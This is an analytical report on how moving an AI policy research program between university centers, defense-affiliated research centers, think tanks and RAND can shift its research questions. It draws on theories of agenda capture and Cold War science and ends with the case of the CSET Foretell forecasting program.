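# How a Change of Host Institution Alters AI Policy Research

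## The kinds of host and the rules each works under

A program that asks large groups of people to forecast events in technology and security has had three hosts: a policy center at Georgetown University, a defense research center at the University of Maryland, and the RAND Corporation. It belongs to AI policy research, the study of how governments, militaries and companies should develop, buy, use and regulate artificial intelligence. People do this work in university centers, institutes that depend on foundation money, think tanks, and centers that the US Department of Defense (which now also uses the name Department of War) supports under long-term agreements. When a program moves between these kinds of host, its readers and funders have reason to ask whether the research will change.

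### Host, funder, sponsor and user

The host is the institution that employs a program's staff, houses the program and sets its working rules. The funder pays for the program. A sponsor is a government agency with a long-term agreement to fund and direct a research center. A user is the person or office whose decisions the research should inform. In this report, a move is a change of host in which a program keeps some of its staff, method, name or assets.

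A program's host, funder, and audience can each change while the others stay the same. A foundation can keep funding a university program after the program joins a think tank. A government agency can replace the contractor that runs a center while remaining its sponsor. A program can also keep its offices and grant but start writing for a congressional committee instead of other scholars.

New staff bring their own interests, and events lead every program in a field to take up the same new subject at about the same time. Selection is also a problem. A program may move because its agenda had already changed, in which case the new host did not cause the change.

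### How a reader could observe a shift

A program's choice of research questions is the easiest thing to check. A reader can collect the titles of everything the program published in, say, the two years before a move and the two years after, sort them by topic and compare the shares. This comparison shows little without the same data for a similar program that didn't move. If both programs turned to language models in the same year, the move probably had little to do with the change.

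Front matter and release records show who a program's research is for. Many reports name the office that requested them, and some organizations disclose how much of their work goes only to a client. Checking these records also helps readers avoid misinterpreting a program's public topic list. A program that starts writing restricted reports will seem to drop subjects its staff still work on, because those reports never appear on the list.

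Values are harder to identify. The word here means what a program's texts treat as the goal, such as national advantage, public safety, rights or scientific knowledge. Recommendations are probably better evidence of values than mission statements, which organizations write partly to please funders. A paper on advanced chips that ends with a plan to keep them from a rival country has a different goal from one that ends with a plan for international inspections, even if the two share a title and most of their data. Counting topics cannot settle whether a change in goals amounts to agenda capture, a lasting turn toward the interests of a funder, sponsor or host.

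### Gifts and contracts

The form of funding matters as much as its source. A gift leaves its use largely to the recipient, while a contract specifies work that the recipient owes to the payer. The rewritten research chapter in the *FAR Overhaul* of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the US government's purchasing rulebook, makes a related distinction. An agency may use a contract only when the main purpose is to acquire something for the government's own direct benefit or use. An agency that wants to support research for some other public purpose should use a grant or a cooperative agreement.

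Grants and many foundation awards fall between gifts and contracts. A donor can fund "AI and security" in general, or a named project with a budget, a schedule and a list of promised reports. The second kind may legally be a gift, but it gives a researcher little more freedom over the question than a contractor has. Judging a program's independence by what its funding is called is therefore risky.

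### University centers

A university center is a research unit inside a university, usually led by a faculty member. The director and researchers choose their subjects within the terms of their funding. No acquisition rule prescribes how these centers work, so their rules come from university policy and the terms of each award, and these rules vary a good deal.

University researchers customarily publish without asking permission or having a dean or donor read the paper first. A contract may give the funder some weeks to check a manuscript for confidential material, but many universities refuse contracts that would let a funder forbid publication outright. The tradeoff for this freedom is that a university center has no special claim on government data, so its staff work mostly from public documents, purchased data, interviews and whatever an agency agrees to release.

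A center can usually take gifts, grants and contracts from many sources, subject to the university's approval. It can close because the grants run out, the director leaves, or administrators want the space and money for something else. When that happens, its tenured members keep their jobs and can keep working on the same questions in another department, but research staff on short contracts generally cannot.

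### Foundation-funded institutes and security think tanks

A foundation-funded institute is an independent nonprofit funded mainly by gifts and grants from philanthropies. Its director and board set the agenda, and its managers decide what to release and when. A donor has only the formal powers that the gift agreement grants, if any. But a donor who supplies most of the budget can influence a draft without reviewing it, because the staff know when the money runs out. The institute has no privileged access to government data. Its board decides which money to accept and can dissolve the organization, though the loss of a single large donor may force it to close.

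A security think tank studies defense and foreign affairs, usually with a mix of money from foundations, governments and companies. Each grant, contract or annual contribution has its own terms, so a researcher may choose the subject of one report while a paying client chooses the subject of another and reads the draft. Former officials on the staff often provide informal access to people in government, and a government contract may add access to documents for that one project. The think tank's managers control publication unless a contract provides otherwise. The board again decides on closure.

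Outsiders seldom see the agreements that matter most for these institutes and think tanks, but the government publishes the rules that the defense centers work under.

### University affiliated research centers

A university affiliated research center, or UARC, is a center inside a university that has a long-term agreement with a US defense sponsor. Gallo (2026) counted 15 of them in *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*, a Congressional Research Service report updated in May 2026. In fiscal 2023, federal commitments to a single UARC ranged from $355,000 to $963 million.

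No statute defines the UARC. The rules are in the Department of Defense's *University Affiliated Research Center (UARC) Management Plan* (2010). To qualify, a university laboratory must receive an average of more than $6 million a year from the department without competition, for an engineering, research or development capability that the department considers essential. Centers that existed before fiscal 2010 keep an older threshold of $2 million. The plan was written with scientists and engineers in mind, and a policy program that joins a UARC has to work within its rules.

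The office that wants a piece of work defines the task, pays for it and explains why this particular UARC should do it. Each task must fall within the center's core competencies, the fields listed in a written statement that senior research officials in the department approve. The university's researchers have some say, since the center is supposed to work with its sponsor and the paying offices to define and rank the work, but they must respond to the department's overall priorities.

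The plan has no rule on publication, so a researcher who wants to publish must check the contract and the university's own policy. The plan also expressly preserves the authority of university trustees. Two UARCs could therefore treat the same manuscript differently. UARCs have broad access to data, which can include sensitive government files and suppliers' proprietary information.

A UARC may take money from other sources, and that money falls outside the plan. It may also compete for science and technology work unless its defense contract forbids this. It generally may not use expertise built with defense money awarded without competition to bid against industry for development or production work. If it opens its capabilities to one industrial partner, it must open them equally to all potential partners, so an AI program there could not reserve its testing for a single model company.

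The sponsor reviews whether the center's fields are still relevant and whether its tasks fit them about every five years, when the main contract comes up for renewal. The plan contains no procedure for closing a center. If the department stopped paying, the university would still own the laboratory and could in principle keep it running on other funds.

### Federally funded research and development centers

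A federally funded research and development center, or FFRDC, serves a federal agency, but a university, nonprofit organization or company runs it under contract. Gallo counted 41 FFRDCs across the government in February 2026. Most are laboratories, and 10 are study and analysis centers, which advise agencies on policy and strategy and are the natural place for AI policy work. The Department of Defense sponsors 10 FFRDCs, five of which are study and analysis centers.

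The basic rule for federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) is section 35.017 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers*. An FFRDC exists to meet a special long-term need that neither the government's own staff nor ordinary contractors can meet as well. It gets more access than an ordinary contractor to government and supplier data, including sensitive and proprietary data. In return, it must act in the public interest "with objectivity and independence", stay free of organizational conflicts of interest and disclose its affairs fully to its sponsor. Since February 1, 2026, defense contracting officers have used a rewritten version in place of the codified one, under the Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 35* (2026). The new version is shorter and renumbered,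 but it keeps the special access and the duties that go with it.

The Department of Defense's *DoD Federally Funded Research and Development Center (FFRDC) Program* (2018), an instruction to the department's own offices, sets out the steps for starting a study. A study begins with an office that needs an answer and has money to pay for it, which the instruction calls the work sponsor. The work sponsor writes a project description with a research design, method, schedule and list of products, and must justify using an FFRDC rather than another source. It may talk with the center's analysts while it writes, and this is the analysts' main chance to reshape the question. The description then goes to the primary sponsor, a senior official responsible for the whole center, who must approve all work before it goes on contract, including work for agencies outside the department. This approval requirement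 is the sharpest difference from a UARC, whose primary sponsor should not turn away other defense offices without sufficient cause.

An FFRDC may also carry out independent research that its primary sponsor knows about but does not direct, on subjects of possible interest to the department. A policy program that moved to an FFRDC could use such research to continue an earlier line of questions. How much it could continue would depend on how much of the center's money the agreement set aside for this work.

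Congress also caps the staff time that the department may buy from its FFRDCs each year. The Department of Defense's web page *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDC)* gives a ceiling of 6,053 staff-years, of which study and analysis centers share 1,148. Requests far exceed the ceiling, and Gallo cites a 2018 finding by the Government Accountability Office, the congressional audit agency, that the department postpones some of the work to later years. A primary sponsor must therefore rank requests, and a question can drop out of a center's program because another office's question was more urgent, even if no one objected to it.

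The Department of Defense instruction requires the agreement between sponsor and contractor to describe a process for review before publication. It leaves the individual agreements to set who decides, how long the review may take and what grounds justify a refusal. The center must also send the results of its defense work to the Defense Technical Information Center, the department's report archive, with exceptions for top secret and certain other classified material. Archiving a study gives officials elsewhere in the department a chance to read it but does not make it public.

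An FFRDC may not do commercial work, and it needs its primary sponsor's prior approval to work for anyone outside the department. Conflict-of-interest rules also apply to individual researchers. Those who can shape findings generally have to disclose any holding of more than $15,000 in a single company, unless the contractor checks for conflicts task by task. This gives a study of AI suppliers real protection, and many university centers and institutes have no rule so specific. Gallo also cites a 2019 audit which found that all five defense study centers had conflict policies in line with the rules. The audit covered only policies and practices on conflicts, so it doesn't show that the centers' conclusions are independent of the offices that pay for them.

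The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Sponsoring agreements* limits an agreement with an FFRDC to five years, and the sponsor can renew it only after reviewing whether the need still exists and whether someone else could meet it. The sponsor may then continue the arrangement, change the center's fields, invite other organizations to compete to run it, or give it up. If the sponsor gives it up, another agency can take over the sponsorship. If none does, the regulation's rewritten text requires the government to phase the center out. Each agreement must settle in advance who owns the assets if that happens. In practice, renewal is the normal result, and many of these relationships last for decades.

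Gallo notes that every defense appropriations act since 1993 has barred the Defense Department from establishing new FFRDCs. A new program that wants this status therefore has to join an existing center and accept its mission.

FFRDCs also show how far research can shift without a change of host. Between fiscal 2007 and fiscal 2024, by Gallo's figures, basic research fell from 38 percent of federally funded work at all FFRDCs to 21 percent, and applied research rose from 25 percent to 40 percent. Laboratories account for most of this work, so the totals are weak evidence about policy studies. Still, many centers kept the same contractor throughout. A program that moved to one of these centers midway through the period and then became more applied would have been following an existing trend.

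### RAND inside and outside its centers

RAND, a nonprofit research organization, is the contractor for four of the ten study and analysis FFRDCs. Three serve defense sponsors: the Army's Arroyo Center; Project Air Force, which RAND has run since 1946; and the National Defense Research Institute. The fourth serves the Department of Homeland Security. The four centers together spent $234.6 million of federal research money in fiscal 2024, according to Gallo's list.

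RAND also does research outside these four contracts, for other clients and with gifts, including foundation gifts for work on AI. The FFRDC rules still restrict this work. Under the Department of Defense instruction, a parent organization such as RAND may work for public bodies and nonprofits, but normally not for companies. Its outside work must not duplicate or compete with its centers' core work, or damage their credibility through a real or apparent conflict of interest. The sponsor periodically checks that the outside work does not harm the center. Universities that run FFRDCs are less restricted. To protect academic freedom, they need not disclose their other activities, although the department may end the FFRDC if those activities conflict with its public purpose.

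The effect of moving a program to RAND therefore depends on which part of RAND takes it in and who funds it. The same analyst could study the same subject one year under an Army contract, with restricted data and a review before release, and the next year on a gift, with public data and no Army official involved.

### A hypothetical study under four hosts

In March 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, discussed the department's use of several commercial AI models and said that removing Anthropic's models from its networks would cause minimal disruption, according to Defense One's *Defense Business Brief*. Suppose a researcher proposes to test this claim by studying how far the military relies on commercial AI models and what would happen if a supplier withdrew. The study and its four versions below are invented, but the differences between the versions come from the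 rules just described.

| Host | Question the study might end up with | First reader | Who controls release |
|---|---|---|---|
| University center | How dependent is the military on a few AI companies, and is that acceptable? | Scholars, Congress, the press | The researcher |
| UARC | How can a unit test whether its software still works after a change of model? | The defense office that pays | The contract and university policy |
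| FFRDC | Which military functions would stop, and what backup should the department buy? | The work sponsor | The review process in the sponsoring agreement |
| Gift-funded institute | What should Congress demand before the military relies on a commercial model? | Whomever the institute hopes to persuade | The institute's managers |

At a university, the researcher can keep the question as broad as they like and include the awkward issue of whether the military should depend on these companies at all. But the evidence will be thin. Budget documents show what the department bought, and interviews suggest how people use it, but the researcher cannot watch a unit lose access to its model during an exercise. If the money came through a defense contract instead of a grant, the funder might also see the manuscript.

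A UARC could run that exercise, or something close to it, but only if a defense office defined it as a task and the task matched the center's technical fields. The result would likely be a narrower, more testable engineering question. The researcher could still use other money to write a separate academic paper on the wider issue, provided the contract and the university allow it and the paper leaves out protected data.

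The FFRDC version would probably have the best evidence, since its staff could see contracts, usage records and the suppliers' own information. It would address the question that an office with a budget needs answered. The study could still examine whether the department should rely on these models if the work sponsor is unsure. If the department has already decided, the study will more likely take reliance as given and examine how to make it safer. A critic would call this a change of values. One could reply that an analyst who helps to buy a working backup has done more for public safety than one who publishes an essay against the policy, and the rules alone do not settle the disagreement.

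The institute has the same problem with data as the university, and fewer customs that protect researchers from their managers. But it can move fast and write directly for legislators. The study would depend heavily on the gift that funds it. If a donor who cares mostly about catastrophic accidents gave the money to study them, the work would lean toward nuclear command and away from topics such as the software that orders spare parts.

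An outsider who later compared the four hosts might find only three reports, because the FFRDC's study could stay restricted. A public topic list would then show nothing on the subject from the FFRDC, even though it had studied the subject most closely.

### Conditions that a defense funder can set

A host's rules can also tighten or loosen while a program stays where it is, as two Pentagon actions in 2026 illustrate.

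In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a 90-day review of the department's whole research system. Joseph Jewell, the assistant secretary for science and technology, led the review and identified almost 90 distinct laboratories and centers, according to DefenseScoop's *Data-backed review exposes urgent friction points threatening U.S. defense research enterprise*. The team collected more than 200 data submissions and visited 30 sites, including 33 percent of UARCs and 30 percent of FFRDCs. By Gallo's counts, those shares amount to about five UARCs and three defense FFRDCs, so most of the visits were to the department's own laboratories.

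The review's results came out in June, with 14 recommendations. According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon review asks Congress to fence off $5B over 5 years* (2026), the two leading ones are to create a protected construction fund of just under $5 billion over five years and to raise the cost limit for small construction projects, which need less paperwork, from $9 million to $20 million. Bennet's *OUSW(R&E) Publishes Findings, Recommendations on DOW R&D Reform* (2026) reports that the team also wanted better communication among laboratories, FFRDCs and UARCs. A Ronald Reagan Institute report published before the review had urged the Pentagon to check whether these organizations were duplicating commercial products, according to Defense One. DefenseScoop reported that Jewell's team found no case for merging or closing any of the institutions and proposed reforming the funding and decision-making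 around them.

The review matters for policy research mainly because it shows that a sponsor can demand data from every center at once, ask whether each should exist and propose new funding terms. None of the reported recommendations specifies which questions a study center should research, and the department had set no date for its plan to carry them out.

The university audits had quicker effects. On August 17, 2026, the Pentagon ordered 30 academic institutions to examine their research and financial ties to certain foreign organizations and to report by August 31. Sampson (2026) reported in *Pentagon scrutinizes foreign research ties at 30 US academic institutions* that the institutions risked losing eligibility for future federal research funding. The audits mainly targeted ties to organizations on the Section 1286 list, which names Chinese, Russian, Iranian and other organizations that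 the department regards as a security risk. The department may not pay for fundamental research that involves collaboration with anyone on the list.

In October the department announced more than 80 "termination-related actions" across the 30 institutions, according to Harper (2026) in *Pentagon threatens universities that have ties to 'foreign entities of concern'*. Some ended relationships with organizations on the list. Others were precautionary and concerned organizations not on it, so at least some universities went further than the list required. The announcement did not name any university that would lose its defense money, and Michael hinted at further audits.

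Georgetown, the forecasting program's first host, was among the 30. The order went to whole universities, so a center with no defense funding could lose a foreign partner because colleagues elsewhere on campus depend on the Pentagon. The published totals do not identify the projects, so it is unknown whether any AI policy center lost one. If a center did, and did less work on China as a result, a comparison of its topics before and after August 2026 would show a shift even though its host and staff had not changed. The cause would be a condition set by a funder that may never have paid the center.

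## What theories of agenda capture predict

Agenda capture is a lasting shift in the questions a program studies, toward the interests of a funder, sponsor or host and away from the questions it would otherwise pursue. If a policy center did less work on China after the Pentagon's audits of August 2026, the drop would count as capture only if it outlasted the audits, served an interest of the Pentagon and exceeded any decline that would have happened anyway. A center that lost a Chinese partner for a year and then found another would not meet this definition.

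Under this definition, a funder can capture an agenda without intending to, and researchers can go along without noticing. The definition is difficult to apply because it requires a comparison with what the program would otherwise have done, which nobody can observe directly.

### Three things that resemble agenda capture

Regulatory capture occurs when a public authority serves the industry it regulates at the public's expense. It differs from agenda capture in whose behavior changes. An agency that drops a safety test because AI companies lobbied against it is an example of regulatory capture. A research center that stops asking whether such tests should be compulsory, after an AI company becomes its main donor, may be an example of agenda capture. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) find that people most often justify regulatory capture by appealing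 to innovation, red tape and the national interest. A captured research center could make regulatory capture easier by supplying officials with studies that start from those assumptions.

Findings are biased when the analysis favors an answer that someone wants. An analyst with no tie to the funder can test for this by studying the same question with the same data. For example, a center might report that an AI tool halves the time officers need to plan a supply route. If the outside analyst finds no saving, the center's result was wrong and possibly biased. Even if the analyst confirms the saving, the center may have stopped asking whether officers plan worse routes when they rely on the tool.

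The historian Naomi Oreskes has written about both problems, according to *Exploring the Depths of Scientific Patronage*, a review of her book *Science on a Mission* in Issues in Science and Technology. Her earlier book with Erik Conway describes a deliberate corporate campaign to mislead the public about tobacco and climate change. *Science on a Mission* describes oceanographers whom the US Navy funded for decades. The reviewer finds no malicious intent, and the oceanographers made major discoveries, but the Navy's priorities still left what Oreskes calls "domains of ignorance".

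Capture is hard to distinguish from ordinary responsiveness to a user, because a program should change its questions when it learns what a decision-maker needs to know. The best test is whether the program studies questions that the user needs answered but would rather avoid. For example, an Army office that plans to buy an AI system for sorting maintenance reports needs to know whether clerks with a spreadsheet would do as well. A responsive program would include the clerks in its study, since a bad purchase would hurt the office, while a captured program would compare only AI systems.

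Another check is what analysts at an FFRDC study when they have discretionary money for independent research. If they return to their old questions, the sponsor's tasks have taken up their time without changing their interests. But the sponsor also knows about this research, so a cautious analyst might still avoid awkward subjects.

### Undone science

Agenda capture also affects which research goes undone. Undone science is research that some group has reason to want but that no institution pays for or carries out. In *Undone Science*, Frickel, Gibbon and colleagues (2010) attribute it to control over funding. Elites set the priorities of public and private funders, and research is expensive, so it tends to follow the assumptions and interests of privileged groups. They call this "only a tendency" because funders differ, elites disagree, scientists keep some autonomy, and some projects need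 no outside money.

One of their cases is a dispute over chlorine around the Great Lakes in the 1990s. Greenpeace and a joint US-Canadian advisory commission wanted governments to treat thousands of chlorinated industrial chemicals as a single class and presume them dangerous. Industry and regulators insisted on judging each substance separately. Critics replied that there were too many chemicals and byproducts to check this way. Research on alternatives to chlorine lacked money and trained people. More studies of single chemicals therefore supported the existing policy, however careful each study was. An AI policy center could do something similar by testing one military model after another without asking whether the military should use such models for the task at all.

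Anyone who claims that science is undone also has to identify who wants it done. In more than 45 interviews and five focus groups at a British breast cancer charity, very few supporters wanted a say in research priorities, and many thought that laypeople should leave those to scientists. Research on environmental causes of the disease mattered mainly to a marginal part of the movement. Frickel and colleagues do not try to settle how far their four cases apply to other fields, and three of the four concern health and the environment.

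### How a host or funder could change the questions

The simplest route to agenda capture is direct tasking, in which a sponsor assigns the studies, as at an FFRDC. Analysts have limited hours, so each assigned study displaces other work. The effect should fade when the contract ends, unless the program has by then hired people for that kind of work.

Changes of staff last longer. Suppose a program has ten analysts who each write two reports a year, and 8 of the 20 reports are about civil liberties. Three analysts who write only about civil liberties leave because they cannot get a security clearance or do not want one, and their replacements write about procurement. The share of reports on civil liberties falls from 40 percent to 10 percent, although none of the seven remaining analysts has changed subject. Someone who looked only at the totals might wrongly suspect that those seven had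 been pressured.

Researchers may also anticipate what a host or funder will welcome and avoid proposing anything else. This self-censorship leaves few records because there is no proposal to reject, but interviews can uncover some of it. In other cases, researchers may change only how they describe their work. According to Issues in Science and Technology, military-funded scientists joked about "bluewashing" their proposals, which meant exaggerating their strategic relevance to improve the chance of funding. Such proposals would overstate how closely the research followed the Navy's aims, so the data that the scientists collected would be a better guide to what the research was for.

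Access to data, equipment and officials makes some questions easier to study than others. The deep-sea vehicle *Alvin* spent its first three years on strategic missions, and oceanographers could not use it for basic research until those missions ended. A policy program that gains access to restricted procurement files will likewise tend to ask questions it can answer with them. The files contain prices, suppliers and delivery dates, and probably very little about the people on whom the military uses a system.

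Measures of success affect promotions and renewals. A university may reward journal articles, while a think tank may reward press coverage and a defense center may reward satisfying sponsors. A measure can also determine which evidence counts, as Frickel and colleagues show in a case of air pollution monitoring. Residents near refineries and chemical plants used cheap samplers, called buckets, to catch peaks in pollution that lasted only minutes. Experts accepted the laboratory method but rejected comparisons between the bucket results and the legal standards, which were averages over hours or longer. When Shell Chemical began its own monitoring in Norco, Louisiana, in 2002, it also set out to measure long-term averages. The residents had prompted more research, but it did not address the peaks that worried them.

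These routes should work at different speeds. The times in the table are rough estimates based on how long studies, hiring and reviews usually take.

| Route | What an observer would see after a move | Likely time |
|---|---|---|
| Direct tasking | Reports name a new requesting office and follow its questions | Six months to two years |
| Changes of staff | New authors bring new subjects while the remaining authors keep theirs | Departures within a year, hiring over two to five years |
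| Anticipation | Proposals on awkward subjects dry up, with no recorded refusals | Possibly before the move, during negotiations |
| Access | More studies use restricted sources, and more reports stay restricted | One to three years |
| Measures of success | Formats change first, perhaps from articles to briefings, and subjects later | Three years or more |

A report that appears three months after a move probably reflects decisions made at the old host. Comparing the two years before the move with the two years after would catch most tasking and departures, but could easily miss the effect of new measures of success.

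### Think tanks and boundary organizations

The sociologist Thomas Medvetz argued in *Think Tanks in America* (2012) that a think tank needs scholarly credibility, access to politicians, money from donors and attention from the media, and that too much of any one puts the others at risk. A think tank that behaves like a university department loses its political audience, and one that simply repeats its donors' views looks like a lobbying firm. On this account, a program that joins a think tank should feel pressure from all four needs, not just from donors' opinions, and move toward short, timely reports on subjects that donors and journalists already recognize.

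Journalism can influence what researchers publish as strongly as money can. *Strange Stability* (Matias, 2026), an essay on Benjamin Wilson's history of Cold War arms control, recounts how the physicists Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin submitted a draft to *Scientific American* in support of a weapon. After much guidance from the magazine, the published article opposed it. Both men had contracts with weapons makers at the time, so their funding would have been a poor guide to the position they published.

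The political scientist David Guston took a more hopeful view of organizations between science and politics. His "Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science" (2001) describes bodies that involve people from both sides and answer separately to each. This double accountability keeps such a body stable, because scientists can withdraw their cooperation if it becomes too political and officials can withdraw their support if it becomes useless to them.

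Guston's theory suggests counting the groups that can hold a program to account before and after a move. A program that leaves a university for an FFRDC gains a sponsor that can end the arrangement. If most of its reports then become restricted, outside scholars can no longer criticize them, and the program is accountable mainly to its sponsor. If it keeps publishing and submitting work to journals, the theory predicts a smaller change. Medvetz would probably expect some change in either case, because the program still has to raise money and find an audience.

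### Capture in AI research

Companies own most of the scarce resources for studying AI. *The Steep Cost of Capture* (Whittaker, 2021) argues that the celebrated advances of the previous decade came mainly from data and computing power that a few large companies controlled, rather than from scientific breakthroughs. Dependence on these resources gives the companies influence over academic institutions and over what the public knows about AI. Whittaker, a former Google employee who co-founded the AI Now Institute, compares this influence with the US military's over Cold War science, including the punishment of dissenters.

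In passages circulated by Antonio Casilli, a professor at Télécom Paris, Whittaker adds that companies fund and promote their weakest critics. These are often AI ethics groups that treat corporate power as an abstract problem of governance and take the present industry for granted. Companies also favor technical remedies, such as bounties for finding bias in software, which let engineers decide what bias is and exclude scholars without training in computer science.

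If this argument is right, a policy program that moves should change most where its work needs a company's models or data. A center that tests the newest models for dangerous abilities needs them whoever employs its staff, while one that studies public budgets could do without them. The Cold War parallel makes the mechanism believable, but it doesn't establish how often companies succeed in capturing an agenda.

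The weak critics in Whittaker's account may have held the same views all along. Companies can pick groups that already ask mild questions and make them prominent, which shifts the field's agenda even if no single program changes its own. *Capital and CHI* (2025) also looks at a whole field, research on how people interact with computers. It proposes the term "technological capture", by analogy with regulatory capture, for the way capital structures technology and, through it, research. If a whole field changes in this way, comparing a program that moved to a new host with one that stayed will reveal little, because both have changed.

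Cold War experts could make "stability" mean whatever they needed, and Matias argues that industry insiders who define "safety" or "alignment" can steer the debate on AI. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Cold War arms-control pioneers perhaps weren’t peacemakers we thought they were* (2025), Wilson argues that an elite group of science advisers looked progressive but ended up protecting existing arrangements. Comparing definitions as well as titles is therefore useful after a move, because a program could publish as many reports on AI safety as before while "safety" came to mean the reliability of a weapon instead of the protection of civilians. Matias relies on historical analogy and admits that researchers who call for independent evaluation of AI are also making a case for their own funding.

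### Forman and Kevles on military money

Historians of physics had a similar dispute about the Cold War. Paul Forman argued in "Behind Quantum Electronics" (1987) that military money redirected American physics toward techniques and devices that the armed services could use, while physicists still believed they chose their own subjects. Daniel Kevles replied in "Cold War and Hot Physics" (1990) that physicists kept their own aims and helped shape the military's research programs. He doubted that there was a purer physics for the money to divert them from.

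In a lecture at MIT, Kaiser (2020) reviewed Forman's figures showing that US funding for basic physics grew 25-fold in about 15 years, from the eve of the Second World War to less than a decade after it. In 1949, 96 percent of the money came from defense-related agencies, including the Atomic Energy Commission, which was nominally civilian but ran the nuclear weapons complex. By 1954 the share was 98 percent, although the government had created the civilian National Science Foundation in 1950.

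These figures prove that physicists depended on military money, but not that the money changed their questions. To show that it did, Forman would need to know what American physicists would have studied without it, and hardly any physics funded by other sources was left for comparison. Kevles had the same difficulty in reverse. Physicists who say they followed their own interests may be right, but those interests could have formed in laboratories that the military had already equipped.

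Later work tends to favor a more mixed picture. Heyck and Kaiser (2010), in *New Perspectives on Science and the Cold War*, conclude that the source and scale of funding did not determine results, which sometimes ran against the patrons' expectations. In one military-funded study, scholars at the Russian Research Center interviewed refugees and concluded that the Soviet system was more stable and more popular than American leaders wanted to believe. This is good evidence against biased findings but weaker evidence against agenda capture, because the military still got a study of its main rival. Game theory is better evidence for Kevles's view, because its tools for studying war later became vital to peace studies, which shows that the method was not tied to its original purpose.

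Wolfe, in *Defending Cold War Science*, accepts that most of the military money came with conditions but thinks that histories focused on funding cannot explain why officials believed pure science would help win the Cold War. Isaac (2007), in *The Human Sciences in Cold War America*, recommends connecting postwar trends in the human sciences to developments between the wars and earlier. This matters for selection because, if a school of thought was already growing before the military funded it, the money may have enlarged it without changing its direction.

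AI policy research should be easier to study in this respect than postwar physics, because its programs have several kinds of funders and some have kept the same funder after changing hosts.

### The case against calling a shift capture

A skeptic can accept that a program's questions changed after a move and still deny that anyone captured its agenda. The argument can be put as follows:

Hosts and funders tend to choose programs that already agree with them, so when a program's research shifts after a change of host, much of that shift would have happened anyway.

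Premise 2: A host that is closer to decision-makers helps researchers learn which questions matter, so part of the remaining shift is an improvement.

Premise 3: Every host has interests, including universities, so the program's earlier questions were not neutral either.

Conclusion: A shift toward a new host's interests is not, by itself, evidence of capture or of any loss.

Premise 1 is plausible, since a host has little reason to recruit a program whose work it dislikes. But a program that already agrees with its host can still drift further toward the host's views, so selection and a host effect may both be present. Selection also changes which questions get answered when a funder chooses one of twenty groups and triples its budget, even if that group never alters its plans.

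Oreskes's history gives some support to premise 2. The Navy wanted *Alvin* for practical reasons, and the vehicle later helped scientists discover living communities around deep-sea vents. But because oceanographers had served a single patron, they had weak ties to marine biology. When military funding declined, some of them proposed measuring ocean warming by sending large pulses of sound through the water, and they were surprised when biologists and citizens worried about marine mammals objected. Working closely with one user improves research on the questions that user knows to ask, but it can leave gaps in other areas that remain after the funding ends.

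Premise 3 is true, and people who worry about capture often overlook it. Universities reward novelty and publication in journals that few officials read, and their researchers also chase grants. A program that leaves may escape some bad incentives. Capture is still possible, because the definition does not require a neutral host. It compares the program's agenda with the one it would otherwise have had, including whatever pressures its old host applied. But premise 3 does mean that a change in questions is not enough to show that the new ones are worse. To show that, a critic has to identify whose needs went unmet, and the concept of undone science is useful for doing so.

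The conclusion therefore seems right but modest. It leaves open whether the host institution caused a particular shift relative to a suitable baseline.

### Separating selection from a host effect

If a new host caused a program's research to change, the earlier pattern should continue until the two sides began talking or the program moved, and then shift. If the host picked a program that was already changing, the change should begin well before the talks and continue at about the same pace afterward. The date of the first serious contact matters more than the date of the move, since a program may adjust its work to win a place.

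Moves that a program did not choose provide cleaner evidence. A university may close a center to save money, or a government sponsor may give a research center to a new contractor. If the decision had nothing to do with the center's research questions, selection cannot easily explain a later shift in them. An investigator would still need to check the reasons for the decision, because an administrator who dislikes a center's work may well give the budget as the reason for closing it.

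Programs that the same host turned down would be a useful comparison. If their research questions changed as much as those of the programs it accepted, the host probably had little effect. Rejected programs are hard to find, since hosts have no reason to publish a list of them.

It also helps to look at what a program studies after it leaves its host. If the same staff return to their old questions within a year or two, the host had probably been keeping them from pursuing those questions. If they don't, the host may have changed their interests for good, or they may have wanted to study the new questions all along.

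Private records can settle some cases that published work cannot. A rejected proposal, a marked-up draft or a memo about a donor's wishes may show who removed a question and why. Statistical studies lack this detail but cover many researchers as they change employers or funders.

An investigator should write down the host's interests before looking at the results. Anyone who decides afterward which results served a defense sponsor will find capture in almost all of them, because one could argue that almost any finding benefits the sponsor. For example, a report that praises an AI weapon supports buying it, and a report that criticizes the weapon supports a larger testing budget.

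## Program records: one forecasting program under three hosts

The forecasting program that moved from Georgetown to the University of Maryland and then to RAND suits these tests well. The same foundation funded it and the same company ran its website under all three hosts, so a new funder or new software can't easily explain a change in its questions. It also left public records from each period, including announcements, annual reviews, user guides and some lists of questions.

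### Three hosts in six years

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) opened at Georgetown University in 2019 with a grant of about $55 million from Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving. CSET studies how new technologies, especially AI, affect national security. Its founding director, Jason Matheny, had previously directed the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies.

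In June 2020 CSET opened Foretell, a website where anyone could register and estimate the probability of future events. CSET's *Introducing Foretell* (2020) described it as a pilot project on what technology and security would look like in 2025. CSET noted in a brief on the early results that Foretell's method was a variation on a proposal by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Tetlock had co-founded the Good Judgment Project, which won an IARPA-funded forecasting tournament.

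The program first changed hosts in January 2022. In *Foretell Now Part of INFER Program Supporting U.S. Government Policymaking*, Russell (2022) told the site's more than 2,000 forecasters that Foretell had joined a larger program, INFER (Integrated Forecasting and Estimates of Risk). Adam Russell was chief scientist at the University of Maryland's Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security (ARLIS), which ran INFER with Cultivate Labs, the company behind Foretell's website.

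ARLIS is a UARC, a university center with a long-term defense sponsor. INFER's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2022) listed ARLIS's fields as human and sociotechnical systems, AI and autonomy, and advanced computing. ARLIS's annual report for 2021 described work to understand competition with near-peer powers and to trace supply chains. The report is a useful record of the host's interests because it covers the year before INFER began.

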